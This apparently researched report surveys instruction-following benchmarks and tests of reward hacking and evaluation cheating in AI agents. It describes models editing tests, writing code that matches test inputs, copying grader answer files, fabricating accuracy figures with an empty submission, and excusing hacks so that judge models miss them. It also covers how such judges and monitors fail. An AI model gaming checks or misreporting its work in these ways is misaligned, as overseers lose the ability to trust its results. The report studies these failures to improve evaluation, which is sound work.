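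The team also wrote 29 other types of constraint for training, none of which appears in IFBench. They trained on these and IFEval's 25 using reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each reply and rewards the model when the reply passes. The table shows the results for one model with 8 billion parameters. In AlpacaEval 2, another model grades the general quality of answers.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
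|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for meeting constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and answer quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

With the first kind of reward, the model gained 19 points on types of constraint it had not been trained on, so varied training does generalize. Putting more constraints in each training prompt also helped, up to a point. Training with as many as five or six worked better than training with three or fewer, even though IFBench's prompts have at most two.

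In exchange, the model answered the actual question less well. The team added the second reward, from a model that rates answer quality, to prevent replies like the one about the flower shop. They describe the resulting loss in instruction following as slight, which may be fair for IFEval, but on IFBench the model lost about three-quarters of its gain. These results come from 1,100 training steps, and longer training might have recovered some of the loss.

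### Skill or priorities

Some of IFBench's constraints are hard to reconcile with the task, so a model's score depends on its priorities as well as its skill. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. A clear recipe has to repeat words, so the model must either write a worse recipe or break the rule. Many models prioritized the recipe, but those trained on constraints tended to prioritize the rule.

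To measure this, the team showed GPT-4.1 the request without the constraint and had it rate how well replies answered the request. GPT-4.1 rated the model's replies lower after the training than before, although the model met more of the constraints. The model's IFBench score rose, so that score alone would not have shown the decline.

Another of their experiments separates answering from meeting the constraint by giving the model a finished answer to rewrite so that it meets the constraint. One trained version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.7% on IFBench when rewriting, compared with 45.9% when it had to answer and meet the constraint at once. Evidently it could meet many constraints that it broke while doing another task. But a version trained from the raw model, before any tuning as an assistant, did worse when rewriting (50.0%) than when doing both together (55.8%).

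### What the current scores show

IFBench scores have risen a lot since 2025. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing company, lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The 0.4-point lead is equivalent to about one prompt in 300, while the choice of prompts alone gives each score a margin of error of about four points.

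Models rank differently on IFBench than on general capability. In May 2026, Ai2, where Pyatkin and most of her colleagues work, reported that leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6% on the test. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index at the time. A model can therefore be very capable in general and still do badly on IFBench, which suggests that it measures something distinct from general capability. Many benchmarks lack this discriminant validity.

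Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that most companies put more effort into training for coding and tool use, and that this rarely improves instruction following. He also said that scores cluster by model family, which fits his explanation but could have other causes. Ai2 has published its training constraints and the programs that check them, and some companies may have trained on these or something similar. Others may have taught their models to prioritize a useful answer over following an awkward rule. If so, a lower score might reflect a choice that many users would prefer.

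### Instructions that go against habit

Companies usually train models on sample answers that are correct, tidy and well laid out. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists such conventions and reverses them to create eight types of instruction. One type requires code without comments. Another might call for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. A third requires the model to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five wrong.

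Experts wrote the first questions, language models generated more from them, and experts reviewed the results. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. OpenAI's o3, on its high reasoning setting, scored highest, with 75.7% in English and 76.5% in Chinese. Among the models compared, Qwen3-235B-Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on this test, which suggests that IFEval misses part of the skill of following instructions. All these models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current systems would do.

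One of the eight types, question correction, requires almost the opposite of obedience. In the example, one workshop assembles 36 televisions a day and another assembles 40, and the model must choose their total for 20 days from 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. The total is 1,520, so a good reply points out that every option is wrong. Whoever wrote the question presumably made a mistake and would want to know. By contrast, a model told to get five easy questions wrong on purpose has to follow the instruction literally.

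Averaging these types together hides a weakness in the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. They were better than the non-reasoning versions at following odd instructions overall, but worse at question correction, which requires telling the user that a question has no right answer. In English, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% overall, against 40.3% for the non-reasoning version, but only 5.9% on question correction, against 34.8%. The smaller Qwen3-30B showed the same reversal (11.1% against 27.0% on question correction), as did both models in Chinese.

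Zhang and colleagues blame the failures on habits from training. This is plausible, but they didn't retrain any model to test it. They also grant that their instructions may have little practical use, and compare them with IQ test questions, which people also rarely meet in daily life. But researchers have long studied what IQ scores predict. A test of odd instructions needs similar evidence before anyone can use it to predict how models handle ordinary requests.

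### Grading against a checklist

People can judge whether a reply has pointed out a flaw in a question, or whether a letter of apology sounds sincere, but no simple program can. Scale Labs' *Instruction Following* describes a test in which people grade replies to 1,054 private prompts. More than 40 people wrote the prompts, partly to cover what IFEval leaves out because a program can't check it. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, retired the test in January 2025.

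The cheaper alternative is to have a language model grade each reply against a checklist. If a user asks for a warm apology to a customer without a promise of a refund, the checklist might cover whether the reply apologizes, sounds warm and avoids promising a refund. InFoBench, an early benchmark of this kind, splits each instruction into single requirements and has a model judge them one at a time. FollowBench also uses a model as judge and adds requirements step by step to see where the tested model begins to fail. Unlike IFEval, a checklist can also test whether the reply does the task, which the flower-shop reply would fail.

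The judge adds errors of its own. When Zhang and colleagues compared their first judge with human experts, it was right 88% of the time. They then chose the best judge for each type of instruction, adjusted the grading forms and added sample verdicts, which raised the figure to 98%. If they measured the 98% on the same replies they used to make these changes, that figure is probably a little too high.

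If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a fraction e of replies, whether the reply is good or bad, a model whose true success rate is p will on average score

score = e + (1 − 2e)p

With e = 0.12, models with true rates of 75% and 40% would score 69.0% and 42.4%, so the measured gap would be about 27 points instead of 35. With e = 0.02, it would be about 34 points. Errors of this kind bring scores closer together but reverse a ranking only by chance. A judge biased toward one model's style could also reverse a ranking, and its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the bias.

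Errors also build up over a checklist. If there are three questions and errors are independent, a judge that is right on 98% of questions gets all three right for 94% of replies, while one that is right on 88% does so for only 68%.

### Long conversations

People often give an instruction once and expect it to hold for the rest of a conversation. A user might ask at the start for answers without jargon and then discuss a medical report for an hour. IFEval can't show whether a model keeps following such an instruction, because each of its tests is a single exchange.

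Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* benchmark tests whether models keep following an instruction from the user's first message. It also tests whether they use details the user mentioned earlier, keep track of versions while editing a document, and stay consistent with their own earlier answers instead of giving in to the user. Language models generated the conversations, and people reviewed and edited them.

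In the MultiChallenge benchmark, a judge model grades each final reply by answering one yes-or-no question that a person wrote for that task. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that switching to a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised agreement with human graders by more than five percentage points. They also revised 54 tasks, including some where more than one reply could reasonably count as correct. Some failures in earlier results were therefore probably due to flaws in the benchmark.

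In the updated results, Gemini 3 Pro led with 65.7%. Google makes both this model and the judge, so the judge could still favour the model even though it agrees better with people on average. The benchmark's makers looked for conversations in which most leading models of the time went wrong, so the score doesn't mean the model fails in a third of ordinary conversations. Gupta and Siegel report that models have improved most at remembering instructions and details, and that editing and consistency remain difficult.

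### Limits on authority

A limit on a model's authority often stops it from doing its task, which a word limit seldom does. If an agent needs a file it has no permission to open, it can't both obey the limit and finish the job. A good test has to create this conflict and make it possible for the agent to break the rule.

AutomationBench-AA, another benchmark on the Artificial Analysis site, comes closer to this than IFEval does. It puts agents in simulated business software and measures the share of objectives they complete without breaking a guardrail. A low score may mean that an agent broke the rules or that it couldn't do the work, so readers would also need the number of violations to tell which.

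Respecting authority also means knowing whose instructions count. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tests this in models that can read images. The user asks the model to copy the text in an image, but the text contains a task, such as a maths problem. A model that solves the problem has obeyed the image instead of the user. The grader passes a reply if it differs from the text in the image by less than 10%, measured by how many characters would have to change. This rule is easy to apply, but it also fails a model that tries to copy the text and misreads too much of it. The test also covers only one kind of conflict, and that kind is harmless.

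Companies often quote format scores in a way that suggests general reliability, but the papers that introduced IFEval, IFBench and Inverse IFEval don't test whether such scores predict respect for limits on authority. A link is plausible, because a model has to notice and remember a rule before it can obey it, whether the rule is about commas or permissions. But a model can obey a rule about commas with almost no effect on its task. The flower-shop reply also shows that training on checkable rules can make a model neglect whatever the program doesn't check, which could include a user's unstated limits.

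To test directly whether models that follow instructions well also respect permissions, researchers could run many models on IFBench and on tasks where exceeding their permissions helps. They could then compare the two rankings after controlling for general capability. Without such evidence, we can't infer from a high IFEval score that an agent will stay within its authorized scope.

### How format affects other scores

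Instruction following also affects scores on tests of other abilities, because a grader may reject a correct answer in the wrong format. Xiao and colleagues found this in general benchmarks for models that read images, where the program that extracts answers failed to find correct answers in the models' replies and counted them as wrong. For instance, a model might read the correct number from a chart but not put it after the word "Answer", where the program searches for it.

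Such failures can change a ranking. Suppose model A solves 90% of the problems but uses the required format only 90% of the time, while model B solves 85% and uses the format 99% of the time. If the two failures are independent, A will score 81% and B will score 84%, although A is better at solving the problems. This may partly explain why, in the study by Desai and colleagues, a shared answer format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared construct did.

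A required format can also make a model's answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reasoned less well when they had to follow a format. A benchmark that demands a strict layout could therefore underestimate a model's reasoning even if every reply follows it.

A more forgiving grader would accept more correct answers, but like IFEval's loose score, it would probably also accept some wrong ones. Xiao and colleagues instead trained models on questions that state the required format, with one program to check the format and another to check the content. This should help models get credit for what they know on benchmarks that use those formats, though they could still fail a new test that uses a different format. Evaluators can also report the two checks separately. If they publish the share of replies in which the grader found no answer, readers can see how much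 of a low score may be due to format.

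## How tests of reward hacking work and why their rates disagree

The flower-shop reply could pass every check because nobody had written a check for the price. To measure how often models exploit gaps like this, an evaluator has to know about a gap in advance and observe whether the model uses it.

A test of reward hacking needs a shortcut that raises the score, a way to detect its use, and an honest option for the model. These requirements conflict. If the shortcut is a file called "answers" in the working folder, a program can easily record when a model opens it, but the model might reasonably treat the file as part of the task. Exploiting a subtle flaw in the scoring program is clearly wrong, but few models will find the flaw, and the evaluator may not notice when one does. And if the honest solution is very easy, there is no reason to look for a shortcut.

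Researchers have tested for reward hacking in three ways. They add a shortcut to a task that a model can also solve honestly, set tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, or have a judge look for hacks in the record of a model's ordinary work.

### Shortcuts beside an honest solution

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts in 21 text games, including Wordle, sudoku and Battleship. While playing, the model can explore a simulated set of files. In the single-player games, it can read a file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. One bug in Wordle, for example, fills out a short guess with letters from the secret word. In the two-player games, the model can read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. Because the team planted every shortcut, a program can record each use without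 a judge.

Twelve models played each game in five series of three. The hack rate is the share of series with at least one hack. Averaged over the four kinds of hack, it ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the models differed widely in which kinds they used, as these five show.

| Model | Reads solution | Exploits bug | Reads opponent's instructions | Alters what opponent sees |
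|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's hacking in one setting does not predict its hacking in another. Their data are consistent with this for reading solutions and exploiting bugs, where the rank correlation across the twelve models is only 0.08, although with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. But the correlation is 0.79 for the two hacks against an opponent, perhaps because the files they involve are in the same folder and a model that finds one also finds the other. Hacking seems to carry over between closely related shortcuts, but an overall rate still depends heavily on which kinds of shortcut the test includes.

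*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer jobs, such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up a program. Agents can cheat by exploiting weaknesses common in real test set-ups, such as grading files they can read. In one task, the agent has to extract matching IDs from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 found a file of ready-made IDs meant for the grader and copied them in two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a predictive model but found that the submission checker never opened the model. It made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file.

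Fixed rules search the log of each run for six kinds of hack, including tampering with scoring scripts and faking the output of a required step. A separate program checks the answer, so a run can have a correct answer and still count as a hack. Hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero.

DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but had a rate of only 0.6%. DeepSeek later trained V3 mainly on sample answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, so the gap suggests that reinforcement learning encourages hacking. However, Thaman acknowledges that the two models differ in all of their later training, not just in this respect. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, with rates of 0.9% for GPT-4o and 6.8% to 11.8% for four models trained heavily by reinforcement learning to reason. The comparison between Anthropic's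 models is weaker evidence because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a higher rate (3.9%) than Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also older, and Anthropic may have trained the newer model to hack less.

The smallest rates deserve some caution because they don't fit the reported sample size. Thaman describes ten instances of each of the four job types per model, with six scored steps each, so a single hack on one job type would be 1 in 60, or 1.7%. It would still be more than 1% if the longer chained runs count too. V3's rates of 0.4% to 0.8% on individual job types can't be simple proportions of that many results. A difference between 0.6% and 0.9% is meaningless, though the gap between V3 and R1-Zero is large enough that this problem hardly matters.

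### A shortcut in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) put the shortcut in the data instead of in the files around the task. An agent writes a prediction program and tries to improve the program's score on a public test set. The team then scores the program on a hidden test set with the shortcut removed.

In one of the three tasks, several rows of data come from the same source, such as one device. The number to predict is

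y = β·x + b + noise

Here x is the list of measurements in the row, β is a fixed set of weights that the agent can learn, and b is an offset specific to each device. The team made the first term account for about 40% of the variation, the offset for 40% and noise for 20%. A program that learns only β can explain at most 40% of the variation. If it also averages each device's earlier values, it can approach 80% on the public set, where the same devices appear again. The offsets don't help on the hidden set, because every device there is new.

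In the second task, the training data contains hidden near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, the labels are set by coin flip, so the honest result is 50% accuracy and a report that there is nothing to learn.

Two judge models classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, across seven agents with about 180 runs each. The rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Half the runs included a rule against counting improvements that came from leaks, duplicates or overlapping sources. The rule cut the overall rate by 6.2 points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while the other six agents' rates fell by an average of only about three points.

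It is debatable whether the runs without this rule show cheating. A statistician who expected the same devices to come back would routinely use their offsets. The instructions asked for the lowest error, and their sample log listed an attempt to use the average for each group, which is the shortcut in the device task. The 54.0% is better evidence of reward hacking than the 60.2% because the agents in the 54.0% runs had been warned about these specific shortcuts.

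### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids arguments about what counts as a hack by making honest success impossible. It takes programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written instructions. The instructions might ask for a function that doubles a number, while a test passes only if doubling 2 gives 5. The agent must follow the instructions where the two conflict, so any agent that passes the tests has broken the rules. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test's input, or created an object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with.

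A language model wrote the altered tests. For the 349 SWE-bench tasks, which involve repairing real software, the team confirmed that neither the original correct repair nor the unrepaired code could pass them. They could not do this for the 103 shorter LiveCodeBench problems because those come without standard solutions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test had a wrong answer, but on only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. The tasks in the two sets differ in length, number of files and the tools the agent had, so it's hard to say what caused the difference.

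The honest response to an impossible task is to stop and report the problem. The prompt included this instruction, but the harness kept returning feedback about failed tests and prompting the agents to try again. When Zhong and colleagues added a way to end the task by calling for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. OpenAI's models evidently did much of their cheating because they had no accepted way to give up.

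Thaman argues that impossible tasks measure a model's capability for fabrication, while tasks that offer a shortcut alongside an honest solution measure its propensity. The GPT-5 result counts against this division. The option to call a human didn't make GPT-5 any less able to cheat, so the 45-point fall in its cheating rate must reflect a change in propensity.

### Judging the record

Using a judge is the most flexible design because a judge can look for hacks that nobody planned, but the hack rate then depends on the judge's standard. In *Incident-Arena*, a test of agents that repair faults in computer systems, the judge is GPT-6 Astra, which gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. *Incident-Arena* (2026) counts a score of at least 0.3 as an attempt, which includes searching for solution files without using them, and a score of at least 0.85 as an exploit. An exploit is successful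 if it also earns the reward. If 20 of 100 runs scored at least 0.3, six scored at least 0.85 and four of those six earned the reward, the hack rate would be 20%, 6% or 4%, depending on which of these categories counted as a hack.

Judges also miss hacks. The impossible tasks offer a rare way to measure how many, because every pass is a known cheat. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models review such runs, the models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. At a true cheating rate of 54%, judges that catch 42% to 65% of cheats would report a rate of 23% to 35%, ignoring false alarms. In one missed case, an agent was supposed to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names. The agent kept giving those names priority, as the altered test required, and the judge accepted its excuse of "backward compatibility".

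The two judges in BAITBENCH agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third judge from another company gave a similar overall rate. But all three followed the same instructions, which required them to count even "ordinary optimization" as hacking if the result scored well in public and failed on the hidden set. A run could therefore count as a hack even if the agent never chose to cheat. Prasad and colleagues also compared the judges with human reviewers, mostly on difficult cases, and each judge matched the humans on 19 of the 25 runs with clear verdicts.

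### Why the rates have no common scale

Published rates for o3 alone range from 0% for reading an opponent's instructions, to 11.8% on Thaman's tasks, to more than 85% on impossible tasks with a loose prompt. One benchmark's rates can't be converted into another's, because benchmarks can rank models differently, as TextArena (the benchmark of text games) and BAITBENCH do for the four models tested on both.

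| Model | TextArena, average | BAITBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | 62.2% |

Rates disagree partly because some tests make the shortcut easier to find than others. Roth and colleagues hid the solution to Wordle at six levels of difficulty, from a file whose location they gave in the prompt to an encrypted file among many decoys. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in no run at any harder level. An evaluator could therefore have reported either 100% or 0% for the same two models, depending on the level used. Giving the location may also make reading the file seem permitted, so ease of finding it might not explain the whole difference.

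Rates of reward hacking may also depend on how easily others can detect a hack. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues formally that if two agents are equally wary of detection and could earn the same by honest work, the one whose task leaves less evidence of cheating will cheat at least as much as the other. Made-up figures in a research report may leave little trace, whereas a hack in a short, fast piece of code has to appear in the code itself. A comparison between agents on different tasks would partly measure this difference between the tasks.

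Models also tend to hack more when the honest route is harder. Thaman made harder versions of the same jobs, raising the typical honest solution from 12 commands to 23, and every model hacked more. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.2%. The harder versions also contained more decoy files, which may explain some of the increase. But Roth and colleagues found the same tendency when they raised the difficulty only by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

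On impossible tasks, the pattern reverses, and agents cheat more on tasks that were easy in their original form. This is more consistent with the other results than it seems, because honest work on an impossible task always fails, however simple the software is. Complicated software therefore only makes it harder to work out how to cheat.

Prompts can change the rate more than anything else. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1% under a stricter prompt that told it to stop if it found a faulty test and not to shape its code around it. Such instructions don't work equally well on every model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which planted shortcuts in command-line tasks, found that a general instruction not to hack lowered the rate for most models, but a Gemini model hacked in 59.8% of runs with that instruction and 47.7% without it.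 The Gemini model still hacked in 16.3% of runs when the prompt named the forbidden folder.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, and chose not to pool results from tests that measured different things. The reward hacking rates of 13.9%, 57.1% and 76% also come from tests that measured different things, so their average would not describe any particular model or situation.

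### Willingness and ability

A model may leave a shortcut alone because it declines to use it or because it never found it. It may also have solved the task honestly and had no need for one. If a model tries the honest route first and looks for a shortcut only when that fails, its hack rate is roughly

rate = (1 − h) × f × w

where h is its chance of solving the task honestly, f its chance of finding a shortcut it can use, and w its willingness to use one it has found. Suppose models A and B have the same willingness, 50%. B is much more able, both at honest work and at finding loopholes. On an impossible task, h is zero for both.

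| | Solves honestly (h) | Finds shortcut (f) | Hack rate, honest route open | Hack rate, impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 25% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 4% | 40% |

A and B are equally willing to hack. Yet A appears two and a half times as prone to hacking as B when a task can be solved honestly, and B appears more than three times as prone as A when the task is impossible.

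Real benchmarks disagree in much the same way. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on impossible tasks, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that weaker models hacked more. It gave agents 30 programming projects, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. *SpecBench* defined reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

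This definition also counts honest failures. A weak model may build each feature honestly but fail to make them work together, which would produce a large gap without any gaming. Some gaps did come from plainly deliberate gaming, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. But we can't conclude from the overall trend that weaker models are more willing to cheat.

Ability affects hacking rates in BAITBENCH too. Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest rate of the seven agents, mostly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs. The judges classified 46.8% of its other runs as hacks, close to GPT-5.4's 50.0%.

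*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested models in a coding environment with a flawed grader, measuring separately whether they could anticipate what the grader would accept and how often they exploited it. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed little ability to anticipate the grader and exploited it in only 8% of cases. In other models, training as an assistant seemed to strengthen this ability, while safety training could partly keep them from acting on it. A low rate of hacking could therefore mean either that a model can't anticipate the grader or that it can but safety training restrains it.

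Evaluators can estimate f directly by running the same tasks with permission to look for loopholes, so that the runs test the model's ability to find them. If model B found the shortcut in 80% of those runs and used it in 40% of the impossible tasks, dividing 40% by 80% would give its willingness, 50%. The estimate would be rough, because a model may search harder once it has permission. An easier check is to search the logs for runs in which the model saw the solution file in a folder and left it unopened. These are evidence that it declined the shortcut, but runs in which it never looked in the folder give no evidence about its willingness.

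### What comparisons within one design can show

Many of these problems matter less when a comparison changes only the test environment. Thaman ran the same models on the same tasks before and after moving the grader out of the models' reach, hiding unnecessary files and verifying each step. The average hack rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). This is good evidence that the changes reduced hacking, even though the models' rates might differ in other environments.

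Matching the runs in pairs makes such a comparison more precise. For BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues matched 552 runs with the validity rule to runs of the same agent on the same data without it. The verdict was the same for both runs in 470 pairs. The agent hacked only without the rule in 55 pairs and only with it in 27. The rule evidently reduced hacking, but only by a net 28 pairs.

A developer can test a change in training in the same way, by running the old and new versions of a model with the same tasks, prompt, harness and grader. The developer also needs to measure how often each version solves the tasks honestly and how well it can find shortcuts. A version that hacks less only because it solves more of the tasks may go back to hacking on harder ones. The test should also include kinds of shortcut that the training did not cover, since the TextArena results suggest that a model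 that avoids one kind may still use others.

The rarer a hack is, the more runs a developer needs to detect the same proportional drop in its rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving from 14% to 7%, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 300 independent runs of each version. Detecting a halving from 1.8% to 0.9% takes about 2,600 runs of each.

### Do planted shortcuts give a lower bound?

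Thaman and Prasad et al. both describe their rates as lower bounds. They argue that a test can miss hacks but is unlikely to report ones that didn't happen, so the true rate must be at least as high as the reported one.

Tests can miss hacks. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no hacks, but up to 7% of unflagged runs could still contain one (95% Wilson interval). The 13 models' average hack rate on the standard tasks was about 4.6%, so the missed hacks could outnumber the ones the rules caught. Some models might also recognize a planted shortcut as a test and behave better than usual.

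Tests can also overcount. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and found three false alarms. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a solution file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. They count a model as exploiting a bug even if it puts a large disk on a small one in the Tower of Hanoi because it lost track of the rules. The instructions to BAITBENCH's judges go further and deliberately include some unintended failures.

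Even a perfect count would give a minimum rate only for that test. Test builders look for situations in which models hack, and ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to hack. Thaman's average fell to 0.8% in the hardened environment, so 6.5% can't be a minimum for agents in general. Before building BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues tried five agents on an open-source project in which an agent improves the training of a small language model. They found no clear cheating, even when they set impossible targets and told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results.

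If a test has few false alarms, the lower end of its confidence interval is a reasonable minimum for the model's rate of reward hacking under the test's conditions. For R1-Zero on Thaman's standard tasks, the interval starts at 10.0%, or about 9.4% after removing false alarms at the rate the manual check found.

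## Grading errors and cheating in capability tests

A test of reward hacking counts every hack it detects, but in an ordinary capability test, a successful hack may look just like a solved task, so the grader gives the model credit for a task it didn't do. Graders also reject some correct work.

Suppose a model does a fraction p of the tasks properly, and the grader rejects a fraction r of that correct work and accepts a fraction c of everything else. The model's average score will be

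score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c

If r and c are the same for every model, the errors only bring scores closer together, as judge errors do in checklist grading. Cheating can change how models rank, because some cheat more than others. Suppose model A solves 50% of the tasks honestly and never cheats, while model B solves 40% honestly and passes a quarter of the rest by cheating. A grader that misses the cheating will give A 50% and B 55%.

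### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming skill, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code as it was before the developers fixed it, and has to write a repair without seeing the tests that will grade it. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own repair, not every repair that would work.

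OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, partly to remove unfair tests. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the models or the problems were at fault. Its report *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

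The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required the repair to be written in one specific way. For example, one set of tests fails any solution that lacks a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description, such as repairs to two other bugs that the developers had fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

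These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without cheating, the highest possible score without cheating would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% could gain only about 3 more points.

A model can pass a faulty test if it remembers the original fix from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which together account for 6.2 percentage points of the score. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. OpenAI also questioned models made by Anthropic, Google and itself, and all of them could reproduce details of some problems or fixes. Faulty tests therefore lower scores and also favor models that saw the answers in training, because those models know the unstated requirements.

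OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of the tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, engineers (five per task) judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

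Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. Some tests were too strict and some prompts were vague or misleading, but other tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers chose tests that checked too little as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the figure from the agents' review was 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must include at least ten points from broken tasks, whether the model guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the answer or passed a test that was too lenient. Evaluators could count only the sound tasks, but the two reviews differed on which tasks are sound. The filter may also have missed faults in the 445 tasks it didn't flag.

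OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests, but the examples it published are convincing, and anyone can check them because the problems are public. The audit of SWE-bench Verified is much less informative about lenient tests, because it began with problems that a model often failed, and lenient tests rarely make a model fail.

### Successful cheating in old logs

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched records of its past tests for cases where models had succeeded by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or knowing that it is doing anything wrong. NIST's *Background*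 explains that validity depends on the evaluator's intent, because an unintended solution spoils the measurement even if the model misunderstood the task.

CAISI distinguishes two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model gets information during the test that reveals the answer, such as a published solution. Unlike training data contamination, this can happen even when the task is newer than the model. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

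| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

In CVE-Bench, a model must exploit a known vulnerability to produce a particular effect on a server. In 4.8% of runs, models produced the effect without using the vulnerability. The test has only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. This high rate may therefore reflect a few badly protected tasks more than a general tendency to cheat.

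The 0.3% for Cybench comes from four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Every other model had a rate of zero, so the average is a poor estimate of the rate for the models that were best at searching for answers. People confirmed each case, but the AI reviewers that searched the logs may have missed others, so CAISI calls its figures lower bounds. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports much more cheating on Cybench. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 newer models on 23 Cybench tasks. With a neutral prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of runs passed without signs of cheating. So 37.1% of the passes, or about 15% of all runs, showed signs of cheating.

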